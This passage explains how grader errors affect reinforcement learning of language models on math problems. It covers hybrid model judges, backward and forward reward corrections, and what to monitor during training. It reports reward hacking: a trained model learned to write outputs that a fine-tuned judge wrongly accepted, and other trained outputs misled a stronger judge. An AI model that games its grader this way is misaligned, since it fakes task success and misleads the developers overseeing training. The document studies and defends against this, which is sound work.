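The same thing happened with a real model judge in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems using several graders. Two of the graders were hybrids that sent answers rejected by Math-Verify to a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. One used the judge unchanged, and the other used a version fine-tuned to compare answers, which had higher precision and recall on a fixed set of answers.

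| Grader during training | Best average score on six tests | Did rewards stay close to GPT-4o's verdicts? |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% | – |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% | Yes |
| Math-Verify, then the original judge | 57.3% | Yes |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | No, they separated near step 450 |

With the original judge, the score was 2.3 points higher than with rules alone. More than a third of that gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Still, repairing false negatives seems to help. Xu and colleagues' small judge, TinyV, raised the average score in their training runs from 51.8 to 54.5.

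The model trained on the fine-tuned judge's grades learned to write outputs that the judge wrongly accepted. Its training reward jumped near step 450, and the share of its answers that GPT-4o graded as correct later fell steeply. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best saved version of the model, so it does not reflect this fall.

The fixed test set did not reveal the problem because it contained ordinary answers, while training pushes a model toward unusual ones that earn a reward. The original judge was not safe either, since it accepted many nonsensical answers in a separate test. The researchers suspect that the model they trained was too weak to find these answers, so a stronger model might find them.

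A third judge, xVerify-3B-Ia, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward for the whole run. It gives only a verdict, without written reasoning that a misleading answer could influence. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one run, and chance can decide whether a model finds a weakness. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed.

### Correcting for right answers that the rules reject

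If the errors are random and their rates are known, the training program can correct for them. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The "backward" correction replaces each reward $R$ with

$$\frac{R-f}{J},$$

which on average equals the reward from a perfect grader. It is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to single rewards, so it has the same weakness when $J$ is small.

The "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate. During training, the program estimates this rate by sending about 10% of the answers the rules reject to a small model judge. Suppose the rules accept 430 of 1,000 answers, all of them right, and reject 570. The judge rechecks 57 of the rejects and accepts 7, which suggests about 70 of the 570 are right. The estimated false-negative rate is 70/(430+70), or 14%. Seven answers are too few for a precise estimate, so the program should combine several batches.

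The estimated false-negative rate also depends on the judge. If 70 of the 570 rejected answers are right, a judge with the error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 would accept about 59 of those 70 and about 168 of the 500 wrong answers. The estimate would then be about 35% instead of 14%.

In a test where the rules rejected correct answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rules alone. Egashira and colleagues say that Cai and colleagues' correction effectively changes the learning rate. This fits the theory for random errors, which change the size of the training signal but not its direction.

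Changing the size of the training signal cannot correct its direction. The forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the answer keys contained the model's own typical mistakes. Gupta and Joshi surveyed studies published up to September 2026 and found no test of either correction against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

### What to monitor during training

The training reward rises whether the model is improving or exploiting the grader, so detecting these problems requires regrading the model's current answers with a more trusted grader throughout training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* did this by having GPT-4o grade each saved version's new answers to 1,000 training questions.

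Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers at each check:

| | Step 200 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the training grader | 620 | 760 |
| Right, according to the trusted grader | 600 | 550 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 | 220 |
| Right answers rejected | 10 | 10 |
| $J$ | 0.91 | 0.49 |

The training reward has risen by 14 points while true accuracy has fallen by 5. At step 450, $J$ is still well above zero, so a developer who assumed random errors would expect learning to continue, but the sharp fall in $J$ is a warning sign. Counting the two kinds of error separately also helps, because they can cancel out in the scores.

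The trusted grader can be fooled too. Gupta and Joshi describe one study of open-ended writing tasks in which the trained model's outputs misled the stronger judge that the researchers used as their standard. People should therefore read a random sample of accepted answers at each check, and read more of them after any sudden rise in reward. The final test should use a different grader from the one used in training.

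Using the trusted grader for some of the rewards can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect grader in one training step out of ten, models that had stopped improving too early mostly recovered. Preventing a collapse required using it in half of the steps, and even then the models usually kept writing the feature that the faulty grader rewarded.

Another option is to retrain the judge on the outputs it wrongly accepted. In one experiment this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found outputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The checks therefore need to continue after a repair. If the gap between the two graders starts to widen, the developer should stop the run, fix the grader and restart from a version of the model saved before the gap appeared.
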